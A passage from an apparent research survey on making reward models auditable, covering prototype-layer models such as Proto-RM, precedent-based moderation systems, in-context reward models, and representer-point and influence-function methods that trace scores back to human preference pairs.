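Ma and colleagues kept projection but made prototypes flexible. Their model, ProtoViT, uses a vision transformer as its encoder and gives each prototype four smaller vectors, called sub-prototypes. The model matches the sub-prototype and image patch with the highest cosine similarity, then repeats this with the remaining ones until every sub-prototype has its own patch. Each new patch must be next to the previous one, so the patches stay together but can follow the curve of a neck or wing. Training drops sub-prototypes that don't resemble the others, and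 the prototype's score is the sum of the remaining similarities, scaled up to compensate for the dropped ones. Ma and colleagues then project each prototype onto the closest training patches.

Nauta and colleagues also describe a problem that could be worse for reward models. If one class contains pictures with either a sun or a dog, a model trained to pull pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes may end up with one prototype for both, which no one could interpret. "Responses that people preferred" is a much more varied class than a bird species. People prefer some responses because they are accurate, some because they are short, and some because they refuse a dangerous request. A cluster cost that pulls them together could easily produce prototypes with no clear meaning.

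PIP-Net can also leave a picture unclassified when all its class scores are close to zero. With thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog pictures, a model trained on pets accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. A reward model would have to report the lack of a match separately from the reward, because the policy's optimizer would treat a reward of zero like any other score.

### From parts of pictures to whole texts

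*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) uses prototypes that each represent a whole text. Its encoder is a language model with an extra layer that assigns a weight to each token's hidden state, and the weighted sum is the text's embedding. The model compares this embedding with every prototype, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores, as in ProtoPNet. Training moves each text closer to the K most distant prototypes of its own class and farther from the K nearest prototypes of other classes. A large K slightly improved accuracy, but many prototypes then shared the same nearest training text, which would leave an auditor with fewer different examples to read.

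Xie and colleagues use the word "projection" for a weaker step than ProtoPNet's. Their formula finds the nearest training text of the same class and attaches its words to the prototype, but leaves the prototype's vector unchanged, whereas ProtoPNet replaces it. Ma and colleagues warn against this shortcut. It does less harm when the prototype is already close to its text, and Proto-lm's training left prototypes much closer to their texts than ProtoPNet's loss did.

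To test the explanations, Xie and colleagues asked online workers to guess the model's output from the five most similar prototypes. The workers were right 90% of the time on film reviews and 92% on a question-answering task, compared with 42% and 49% when they saw random prototypes. But every prototype came with its label, and in the sample questionnaire all five matching reviews are marked "positive", so a worker could have answered correctly without reading any of them. The results show that the labels of nearby prototypes predict the output, but are weak evidence that the texts explain it.

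In one of its smaller experiments, Proto-lm comes close to a reward model, using a single numerical output to predict how similar two biomedical sentences are on a scale from 0 to 4. With 25 prototypes, it did somewhat worse than the same two language models without a prototype layer, with mean squared errors of 1.32 against 1.14 for one and 1.16 against 1.08 for the other. The dataset has only 100 sentence pairs, so these differences may not mean much. A single output also means there is only one class, so the separation loss does not apply.

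A long answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, so a prototype for the whole answer may be too coarse. *Learning to Explain* (2025) uses prototypes for sentences. It clusters the training sentences, takes the cluster centres as prototypes, and labels each with its nearest real sentence. The prediction for a text is the sum of the predictions for its sentences. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) matches prototypes to parts of sentences. Both systems classify texts. In a reward model, the prototypes would also have to include the prompt, because "take two tablets" could be good or terrible advice depending on what was asked.

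Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, trained whole language models with a prototype layer, the largest with 1.6 billion parameters. At each token, the model selects the few prototypes most similar to the final hidden state h and splits h into

h = a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ + residual

where a is the cosine similarity between a prototype and the hidden state, and the residual is whatever the prototypes miss. The output layer is linear, so each prototype makes a separate contribution to the prediction. A conventional reward model also ends in a linear layer, r = w · h + b, so the same split would give

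r = a₁(w · p₁) + … + aₖ(w · pₖ) + w · residual + b

Every prototype would then have a fixed value, w · p, and an auditor could see how much of the score came from the residual, which no prototype explains. But Ley and colleagues' models predict text rather than grade it, and they chose not to use projection. They argue that a prototype should represent a range of plausible next words, whereas any one place in the training text has only one. This concern applies to rewards to some extent, since a single verdict may not reflect what most people think. Even without projection, their prototypes stayed close to real data, with average similarities of about 0.94 to 1.00 to the nearest training token.

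The word "prototype" does not always mean an example. In *Prototype Transformer* (2026), prototypes are components inside a language model that collect concepts such as names, dates and illnesses.

### Proto-RM: a prototype layer in a reward model

*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Proto-RM, which is designed to learn from fewer preference pairs. It starts from GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and embeds each prompt together with one response. It has separate groups of prototypes for chosen and rejected responses. Each initial prototype is the average of two embeddings from its group.

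Proto-RM does not score a response's embedding directly. It measures the squared distance d² from the embedding to each prototype and computes

weight of prototype k = exp(−dₖ²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over the prototypes)

new embedding = weighted sum of the prototypes

A linear layer turns the new embedding into a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, and gradient descent adjusts the prototypes along with the rest of the model. During training, Proto-RM leaves out some of the prototypes that most resemble others in their group, which makes it less likely to overfit.

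The number of prototypes can grow. If a response is farther than a threshold λ from every prototype, its embedding becomes a new one. The formula for the threshold is

λ = 2σ · log( α / (1 + ρ/σ)^(D/2) )

where σ measures the spread within clusters, ρ the spread of the cluster centres, and D is the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.1, which makes the logarithm negative. As printed, the formula would therefore create a new prototype for every response until the total reached a cap, so it is probably missing a minus sign.

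Another part of the loss, called the diversity loss, keeps the prototypes spread out:

diversity loss = log( |average distance between prototypes − τ| + 1 )

The distance term is zero when the average distance between prototypes equals the target τ. Two prototypes can still be almost identical if others are far enough apart, so an auditor might find near-duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues compared Proto-RM with an ordinary reward model on three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions, Synthetic GPT-J Pairwise has 33,143 comparisons, and Summarize from Feedback has 193,841 comparisons of summaries. The table shows how often each model picked the response that people preferred, with the ordinary model's accuracy first and Proto-RM's second:

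| Dataset | 5% of the data | 10% | 20% | Ordinary model, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 57.46 / 58.94 | 58.86 / 59.30 | 58.41 / 60.56 | 60.17 |
| Synthetic GPT-J Pairwise | 98.96 / 99.44 | 99.14 / 99.65 | 99.45 / 99.84 | 99.89 |
| Summarize from Feedback | 65.36 / 67.67 | 66.51 / 67.76 | 67.46 / 68.72 | 68.88 |

Proto-RM outperformed the ordinary model in all nine comparisons, by 0.39 to 2.31 percentage points. On the synthetic pairs, the ordinary model was already about 99% accurate, which left little room for improvement. On WebGPT, the ordinary model got slightly worse when its data increased from 10% to 20%, so gains of less than half a point there could be noise.

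Trained on a fifth of the data, Proto-RM roughly matched the ordinary model trained on all of it, as Zhang and colleagues emphasize. But the ordinary model lost only 1.8, 0.4 and 1.4 points on the three datasets when it was trained on a fifth of the data, so Proto-RM's achievement was to recover these small losses.

The researchers also used both reward models to train GPT-J to write summaries. Five people rated the summaries out of 10, and all five gave higher overall ratings to the version trained with Proto-RM, which averaged 7.23 compared with 6.98 for the other. In a timing test, Proto-RM took 28% longer to train and evaluate.

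### Proto-RM as an audit tool

Proto-RM's structure is better suited to auditing than its purpose would suggest. Its weights add up to 1 and its last layer is linear, so the score can be rewritten as

score = sum of (weight of prototype k) × (w · pₖ + b)

The term in the second bracket is the score the last layer would give to the prototype itself. A response's score is therefore a weighted average of the prototypes' scores, much as a nearest-neighbour scorer takes a weighted average of neighbours' verdicts. An auditor could list exactly how much each prototype contributes to the score.

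But the auditor would have no text to read alongside those shares. An average of two embeddings might lie halfway between a summary of a news story and a summary of a break-up, and no text corresponds to that point. Prototypes added later start as the embedding of one real response, but gradient descent then moves them too. The method as described has no projection step, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any explanations.

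Projecting Proto-RM's prototypes onto real responses after training would be easy, but it might damage the scores. ProtoPNet's cluster cost draws prototypes and real patches together before projection. Proto-RM's loss has no such term, so its prototypes could be far from any real response, and projection would then move them a long way. The prototypes' scores also come from training rather than from human verdicts, and nothing guarantees that every prototype in the chosen group scores higher than every one in the rejected group.

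A more basic problem concerns new responses. In the published algorithm, Proto-RM compares a chosen response only with chosen prototypes and a rejected response only with rejected ones. This is possible in training, where the labels are known, but a policy's new response has no label. The following made-up example shows how much the choice of group could matter:

| Prototype | Group | Squared distance | exp(−d²) | Prototype's score |
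|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chosen | 1.0 | 0.368 | +1.2 |
| B | Chosen | 2.0 | 0.135 | +0.4 |
| C | Rejected | 1.5 | 0.223 | −1.0 |
| D | Rejected | 3.0 | 0.050 | −0.6 |

Proto-RM gives the response a score of 0.98 if it treats the response as chosen, −0.93 if it treats it as rejected, and 0.31 if it uses all four prototypes. Assigning the response to a group would be the most important step in the calculation, and a list of the prototypes and their weights would not explain that assignment.

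Zhang and colleagues write that a response's class depends on which group is more common among the nearby prototypes, but their algorithm has no step that does this. With such a step, a small change of wording could move a response from one group to the other and make its score jump. They probably did not use the true labels when measuring accuracy, because the model got only 59% to 69% on two of the datasets, and with the labels it could have scored close to 100% by ranking chosen prototypes above rejected ones. Comparing every response with both groups would solve the problem. *MD-ProTector* (2026), which detects machine-written text, keeps separate prototypes for human and machine writing and uses them directly to classify new texts.

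### What an auditable version would need

An auditable prototype reward model would compute

score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s is the similarity between the new response and a stored response, both embedded with their prompts, and w is the weight of the stored response. Suppose that the policy again advises a patient to take a double dose after missing one. A stored answer that gave the same advice, and that reviewers rejected, has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of −2.0. An answer that told the patient to skip the missed dose, and that reviewers approved, has a similarity of 0.3 and a weight of +1.5. With b at zero, the score is −1.80 + 0.45, or −1.35, and an auditor can read both answers.

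After projection, every prototype would have to be the embedding of a complete, readable response. The developer would then need to freeze the encoder, or repeat the projection whenever the encoder changed, because otherwise the stored vectors would no longer match the embeddings of the displayed texts. The training loss would need a term like ProtoPNet's cluster cost, so that projection moved the prototypes as little as possible.

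Fitting the weights afterwards would be the easy part. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, which is

score of A − score of B = w₁(s₁ᴬ − s₁ᴮ) + … + wₖ(sₖᴬ − sₖᴮ)

The constant b cancels out. With the similarities fixed, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A penalty on the size of the weights would set many to zero, leaving fewer responses to read.

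A stored response should have a positive weight if reviewers approved it and a negative weight if they rejected it. If an approved response had a negative weight, a new response would score lower for resembling it, and an auditor could not make sense of that. Preference pairs do not include these verdicts, so the stored responses would need their own ratings.

Anything else in the network that affects the score should appear in the sum. If the developers kept a residual to preserve accuracy, as Ley and colleagues do, they would have to report its share of every score. Like a nearest-neighbour scorer, the reward model should also flag responses that resemble none of its stored examples.

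No published reward model seems to meet all these conditions, and recent work on interpretable reward models has mostly taken other routes. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add readable features such as length, toxicity and signs of a refusal, then use standard tools to estimate how much each feature mattered. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) looks for training examples that explain a response after the fact, and warns that the explanation can be inaccurate when even the nearest example is far away.

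*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) describes a reward model that calculates its score from concepts people can understand. To reduce the labelling needed, the method first collects the concept labels it estimates will be most informative. An auditor can see which concept lowered a score, but if they think the concept was misjudged, the design provides no past case to compare with the response.

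## Judging new outputs by retrieved past decisions

In nearest-neighbour and prototype scorers, the encoder determines which past cases count, and nobody rules on whether they apply. In another design, a person or a language model reads the retrieved cases and rules on whether each one applies, so every decision includes the kind of ruling the contest test requires. The main evidence on this design comes from content moderation and toxicity ratings. Reward models have so far used retrieved cases more loosely, as examples in a prompt.

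### Retrieve, select, derive

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, borrow their method from courts, where a past decision can settle a new dispute if the facts are similar enough. Software first retrieves the past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new item. A person or language model then marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable, and does not have to explain why, which saves time. Finally, the software adopts the most common decision among the precedents, breaking a tie by choosing the tied decision with the closest precedent.

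Suppose a moderator is reviewing a comment that calls a game's developers clowns. Moderators removed three of the five most similar past comments and kept two, so a majority vote would remove the new one. The moderator rules that two of the removed comments don't apply, because they insulted another user rather than a company. That leaves two votes to keep and one to remove, so the comment stays up. Anyone who disagrees can look up the rulings that excluded those two comments and dispute them.

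If the reader rejects every retrieved case, the software treats the result as a tie with no votes and follows the closest case, even though the reader has just ruled that it doesn't apply. An auditable system should send such items to a person instead.

When a language model reads the retrieved cases, it receives the new item with one past case and its decision, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant". With 15 retrieved cases it makes 15 separate judgments, and an auditor can check any of them by comparing two short texts.

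### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang tested the method with five groups. Three came from the Reddit communities r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute). The 35 participants in these groups decided whether to keep or remove comments. The other two groups, with 60 participants in total, were recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific and rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group had been targets of toxic posts, and the other had seen such posts but never been targeted.

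Some participants saw 15 retrieved cases. Others saw written rules, which were the community's own guidelines or a set of instructions for rating toxicity. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one on record for that group. The table shows the results for people:

| Group | Written rules | Precedents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | 56.0% | 72.1% | 16.1 |
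| Toxicity, targeted | 29.3% | 49.0% | 19.7 |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% | 23.3 |
| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 |

The gain was statistically significant in every group except r/AmItheAsshole. Chen and Zhang suggest that moderators there tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases, such as stories they suspect are invented, which leaves less for precedents to clarify. Language models gained more from precedents than people did, by 20.8 to 32.9 points in four of the five groups.

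The samples of Reddit comments were small. The r/Coronavirus result comes from one batch of ten comments, and the researchers aimed for three people per batch under each method. With three people judging ten comments each, a gain of 23.3 points would be seven judgments out of 30.

An earlier draft of the paper reports that precedents also made members of the Reddit communities agree more with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores rose from 0.14 to 0.74 in r/Games and from 0.07 to 0.49 in r/Coronavirus. Some of this increase is automatic, because people judging the same comment drew on the same 15 cases. Agreement did not consistently improve in the toxicity groups, whose members had similar experiences but no shared community norms.

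### What the reading adds

The draft also includes a baseline in which all the retrieved cases vote, without a reader first selecting the ones that apply. Chen and Zhang found no significant difference in accuracy between this nearest-neighbour vote and decisions based on people's selections. Language models' selections also added little. Most of the gain over written rules therefore seems to come from retrieving the right past decisions, and much less from judging whether each one applies.

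Reading the retrieved cases did help when retrieval went wrong. The plain vote became less accurate with three cases in r/Coronavirus and with ten in r/Games. People's selections held up better, probably because they discarded misleading cases. The rulings would be useful to an auditor even if they didn't improve accuracy, because they give anyone who objects something specific to challenge.

Chen and Zhang compared results for 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases by collecting rulings on all 15 and then dropping the more distant ones. Using more cases generally raised accuracy, but for people who had been targets of toxic posts, using more than one lowered it. Poor retrieval can't explain the drop, because both toxicity groups judged the same posts and saw the same retrieved cases, with only the attached ratings differing. Chen and Zhang think people who have been targets may judge more by context.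 If so, the best number of cases for a reward model would depend on whose judgments it is meant to reproduce.

### Binding and non-binding cases

After ruling on the cases, each participant also gave their own final decision, which could depart from the precedents they had just selected. This produced two decisions about the same item from a person who had read the same cases. The software derived one decision by applying the selected cases as binding precedents, which determined the outcome once the participant had accepted them as applicable. The participant made the other decision using the cases only as examples.

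In the four groups where binding precedents were significantly more accurate than written rules, the free decisions were not. They may still have been slightly better than rules, since the samples were small. The result was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than rule-based decisions, compared with 3.3 points for binding precedents. So making cases binding doesn't always improve accuracy.

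The test also suggests that most participants did not decide on a verdict first and then pick past cases to match. They could have done this, because they saw how each past case had ended and Chen and Zhang define a precedent partly as a case that falls on the same side of the line as the new one. If most had, the derived decisions and the free ones would have been nearly the same.

Binding precedents make decisions easier to audit, whether or not they improve accuracy. Anyone with the list of cases, the rulings and the counting rule can reproduce the decision, and it changes only if someone changes a ruling, corrects a past decision or adds a case. When cases are only examples, the list fails the inspect test because it is compatible with either decision, and a successful objection to one of the cases may change nothing.

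Even binding precedents don't show why the reader accepted a case. If the reader is a language model, its rulings are as opaque as any other model's. But whether one comment resembles another is a much narrower question than whether a comment is acceptable, and a person can check the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

### How non-binding cases sway language models

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured what happens when a language model sees past cases and decides freely. They gave models refund, warranty and insurance requests together with a written policy and three past cases. The 65 requests were close calls, which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each past case was a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed. The researchers varied the facts and the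 recorded decisions separately, and DeepSeek approved this share of requests:

| Recorded decisions | Past cases with stronger claims | Past cases with weaker claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests when it saw no past cases. Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "denied" to "approved" raised approval by 39.1 percentage points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The complaint looks minor next to cases of guests with no hot water at all, and DeepSeek denied it every time when it saw those cases without their decisions.

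These two effects can make a list of cases misleading. Three approvals of stronger claims lowered the approval rate from 51.5% to 40.0%, even though they look like support for approving a request. DeepSeek's stated reasons would not have helped an auditor either. Although only the past cases changed, it cited the policy's clause on amenities that do not function when it approved the hot-water refund, and called the problem a minor inconvenience when it denied the refund.

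Instructions reduced the influence of recorded decisions without removing it. In a separate run, warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. Telling the model outright not to rely on past decisions worked less well, leaving an effect of 29.1 points.

The influence of past cases also varied between models. Yao and colleagues ran the test on three of Anthropic's Claude models and three of OpenAI's GPT models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed the recorded decisions, but the researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In all six, stronger past claims reduced approval by 13 to 41 points when no decisions were shown. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how the same case store affects decisions.

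The study probably shows larger effects than most systems would, because it used close calls and past cases that were near-copies of the request being judged. When the past cases were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek fell to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. However, retrievers are designed to find close matches, and a well-stocked case store would often contain them.

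### Binding votes without a reader

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, in which a vote among past cases decides a post's label without a language model interpreting them. The system retrieves the 16 cases closest to the new post and counts each one's label only if its similarity to the post reaches that case's own threshold. The developers set these thresholds in advance using labelled posts, with higher ones for cases whose warning signs are subtle. The most common label wins, and if no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

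Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging to a level that are assigned to it. CaseLaw averaged 84.6% precision and 83.9% recall, compared with 79.5% and 78.6% for Class-RAG, the best competing system. Class-RAG also retrieves past cases, but a language model reads them and chooses the risk level itself.

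The gap widened after a policy change that altered the correct labels for a fifth of the posts. With the labels in its case store updated, CaseLaw still averaged 82.9% precision and 82.8% recall, while Class-RAG fell to about 66% on both. Class-RAG's case store is also editable, so one possible explanation is that its fine-tuned language model kept applying the old policy. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making past cases binding.

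CaseLaw's accuracy also depends on a model called NoteCap, which turns every post into a structured description with quoted evidence before the encoder processes it. In a simpler test that sorted posts into safe and unsafe, precision on safe posts was 85.6% with these descriptions and 66.0% with the raw text. Because the system compares the descriptions, an auditor would need to read them as well as the posts. The five closest cases never changed between repeated runs with NoteCap, but they changed for 8% to 23% of posts when three general-purpose language models were tested in its place.

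A threshold fixes in advance which posts a case votes on, and it is cruder than a reader's judgment of whether the case applies. Someone who objects that a case about a child does not apply to an adult can ask the developers to raise that case's threshold, but this would also stop the case from voting on some posts about children.

### Reward models with examples in the prompt

Work directly on reward models has mostly used cases as examples. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) wanted existing reward models to work in Indian languages that have little training data. They took up to eight examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi, labelled each as a positive or negative response, and put them in the reward model's prompt. The new question and response come last, and the model scores the response as usual.

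The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer response on one dataset, where guessing would get 50%:

| Language | No examples | Nearest examples | RELIC's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 57.5% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 50.9% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 68.3% | 77.7% |

Retrieving the nearest examples helped a little here, but on another dataset it reduced accuracy in Santali from 61.0% to 54.7%. RELIC does better because it trains its retriever on how examples change the reward model's scores. For each training response, it tries pairs of one positive and one negative example, then trains the retriever to choose the pair that raises the score most if the response is good, or lowers it most if the response is bad.

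RELIC picks examples for their effect on the score, so they need not resemble the new response in any way a person would recognize. This makes them less useful as an explanation. RELIC also retrieves separate examples for each response in a comparison, so part of the difference between the two scores may come from the examples rather than the responses. An auditor could measure an example's effect by deleting it and running the model again, but the result might depend on which other examples remained in the prompt.

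Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, remove the examples from the prompt. They run a language model on up to 130 labelled examples and store the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. A search procedure picks the heads that matter most for the task. To score a new response, they ask the model whether the response meets the criterion, replace the chosen heads' outputs with the stored averages, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

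In the 2025 preprint, the method reached 77.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, using the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same model acting as a judge reached 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt and 72.0% with none. With another open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the method reached 68.8%, while adding eight examples to the judge's prompt reduced its accuracy from 57.9% to 50.7%. The stored averages would be of little use to an auditor, however. Each new response is compared with the same averages of all the examples, so there is no list of cases behind a particular score.

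One very simple model is an exception. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study reward models that see a few of a person's past choices and predict the next one. Their simplest version has a single layer and computes

m = average of (past choice × similarity between the past pair and the new pair)

It then puts m into the Bradley-Terry formula as the score gap between responses A and B. Each past choice is coded as +1 or −1, and training determines the similarity measure. Suppose three past choices contribute +1.8, +0.6 and −0.3. Their average, m, is 0.7, which gives a 67% chance that the person prefers A. Without the third choice, m would be 1.2 and the chance would be 77%. Each example has an exact share of the result, as in a nearest-neighbour scorer, even though the examples are part of the model's input.

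Sun, Xu and Wei compared this version with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 whose many layers can't be broken down this way. On simulated people unlike those in the training data, the simple version was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-2. The simulated people's preferences followed a linear rule, which suited the simple version. The researchers did not test the simple version on text or on real people.

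They also prove that, for some people, this simple version's predicted probabilities stay wrong however many past choices it is given, because a choice shows which response the person preferred but not by how much. Response times help fill this gap, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar simulated people to 89.1% for the simple version and 87.5% for GPT-2. In a real experiment on food choices with 42 participants, it raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 examples. A case store that recorded how strongly people held each preference might benefit similarly.

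### From moderation decisions to rewards

Neither Chen and Zhang nor Lu and colleagues used their decisions to train a policy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a related project that gathers the public's judgments on sample cases and notes that nobody had yet used the project to train or align a language model.

Chen and Zhang's comparison with written rules also gives precedents an advantage, because the retrieved decisions and the correct answers came from the same datasets. Participants with precedents could see how a group had actually decided, while those with rules saw only written guidance. Some of the gain therefore reflects the difference between a community's rules and its practice. Reward models are usually tested the same way, on held-out choices from the people who supplied the training data. But the study did not test precedents on unfamiliar material, which a policy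 may well produce during training.

Turning these decisions into rewards would require a different final step, because a majority vote gives the same result whether the accepted precedents split eight to seven or fifteen to none. A policy could therefore get the same reward for a slight improvement as for none. Averaging the precedents' verdicts would be more informative. If reviewers had approved six of eight accepted cases, the reward would be 0.75, and excluding one of the approved cases as inapplicable would lower it to 5/7, or about 0.71.

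The number of rulings would be a practical obstacle. With 15 retrieved cases per response, scoring a million responses would take 15 million rulings. A language model would have to make nearly all of them, and people could check only a sample.

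## Finding the training examples behind an ordinary reward model's score

All the designs so far require a developer to replace or rebuild the reward model. The main alternative is to keep an ordinary reward model and work out afterwards which preference pairs led to a given score, so that an auditor can read the human choices behind it. This calculation can be exact for the reward model's last layer.

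### A score as a sum over training pairs

Suppose the encoder's features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights of the linear layer, θ. As before, we can ignore the layer's constant. For preference pair i, let dᵢ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The gap between their scores is θ · dᵢ, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the person's actual choice a probability of pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−θ·dᵢ). With N pairs and a penalty that discourages large weights, training minimizes

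loss = (1/N) × (sum of −log pᵢ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²

At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The slope of −log pᵢ is −(1 − pᵢ)dᵢ and the slope of the penalty is λθ, so the two balance when

θ = (1/(λN)) × sum of (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ

The score of a new response with features h is θ · h, which gives

score = sum over all pairs of ((1 − pᵢ)/(λN)) × (dᵢ · h)

The first factor is the pair's weight, which is largest for pairs the fitted model gets wrong and close to zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The second factor, dᵢ · h, is the new response's similarity to the chosen response minus its similarity to the rejected one.

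Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result for networks that end in a linear layer, in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on image classifiers, one of which had mistaken an antelope for a deer. The training images that counted most heavily against "antelope" showed antelopes next to other animals, with labels that named the other animal.

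A made-up reward model with two features, accuracy and length, shows how the sum works. It has three training pairs and λ = 0.1, so λN = 0.3. Minimizing the loss gives θ = (1.48, 0.44). The new response is fairly accurate and very long, with h = (0.5, 2).

| Pair | What the person chose | d | 1 − p | Weight | d · h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The more accurate response | (1, 0) | 0.185 | 0.62 | 0.5 | +0.31 |
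| B | The longer response | (0, 1) | 0.392 | 1.31 | 2.0 | +2.61 |
| C | An accurate short response over an inaccurate long one | (1, −1) | 0.260 | 0.87 | −1.5 | −1.30 |
| Total | | | | | | 1.62 |

The contributions add up to the score, and an auditor can see that most of it comes from one person's preference for a longer answer. Removing a pair and refitting the layer can change the score by a different amount than the pair contributed, because the weights of the other pairs also change. If the developer refits the layer without pair B, keeping λN at 0.3, the score falls by 1.99 to −0.37, although pair B contributed 2.61.

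### Why the exact sum is hard to audit

A real dataset has far more than three pairs. If a reward model fitted to PRISM's 57,900 pairs gave a response a score of 2.0, the average contribution per pair would be about 0.00003. Positive and negative contributions also cancel, so the hundred largest might add up to much more than the score, or to a total with the opposite sign. There may be no short list of pairs that accounts for most of the score. In the memorization study, Verhoeven and colleagues also found that pairs with high counterfactual memorization are rare, so leaving out a single pair usually makes little difference even to the model's prediction for that pair.

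The formula also holds only if training includes the penalty and reaches the minimum, whereas reward models usually get one pass over the data. Yeh and colleagues get around this by refitting the last layer to reproduce the trained model's outputs. For an image classifier, this took less than a minute, and the refitted outputs matched the originals almost perfectly. In a reward model, however, the refitting would use the original model's probabilities as targets instead of people's choices. Each pair's weight would then depend on how much the refitted model's probability differed from the original's, and the formula would no longer include people's choices.

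A more serious problem is that the same preference pairs usually train the encoder too, so the features are not fixed. A thousand pairs in which people chose long answers might teach the encoder to represent length prominently, and the last-layer sum would show none of this. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists this as a drawback of the approach and notes that influence functions take the entire model into account.

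### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a quantity such as a score would change if a training example counted slightly less, without retraining the model. When only the last layer is trainable, the estimated drop in a score from removing pair i is

(1 − pᵢ) × (h · H⁻¹dᵢ)

Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss (N times the average loss) curves in each direction. The formula for a pair's contribution is the same but with 1/(λN) in place of H⁻¹. The Hessian also depends on the other pairs, so removing one pair changes little in directions where the others already constrain θ tightly.

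For pair B in the example, the estimated drop is 1.25 and the true drop is 1.99. The method relies on slopes, so it is less accurate for a change as big as removing a third of the data. The estimate should be much closer when removing one pair out of 50,000.

Researchers include the encoder by replacing the features with gradients, which measure how the score changes with each trainable weight in the network. The Hessian then has a row for each weight, so an exact calculation is impractical for large models.

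Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made such a calculation practical for a reward model built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3. They trained only a small set of added weights, but each gradient still contained 42 million numbers, or 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. Compressing each gradient to about 65,000 numbers reduced the total to 24.4 gigabytes. The compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence of all 100,000 pairs then took 92 seconds.

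They measured each pair's influence on the loss over a small validation set, so their ranking shows which pairs harm the model's judgment on that set, not why a particular response got its score. To test the ranking, they took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response counted as the preferred one. For validation they used pairs in which people had chosen the shorter response. They then measured how likely a flipped pair was to rank as more harmful than an untouched one, where guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80. In a second test, with labels flipped in favour of flattering responses, they reached 0.71. Rival rankings, including one that used nearest-neighbour distances, scored about 0.6. The choice of validation set mattered a great deal. With one from a different dataset, influence functions reached only 0.62.

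The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs it ranked most harmful in the original data to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Someone who can check only some of the labels would therefore find more than three times as many mistakes by starting with the top-ranked pairs as by choosing pairs at random.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of very short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also tried gradient similarity, a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian. The two methods largely agreed on the most harmful pairs, but their agreement on the most helpful ones was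 close to chance. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing influence functions' top 30% lowered it only to about 56%. An auditor who asks which human choices support a model's judgments could therefore get a different list from each method.

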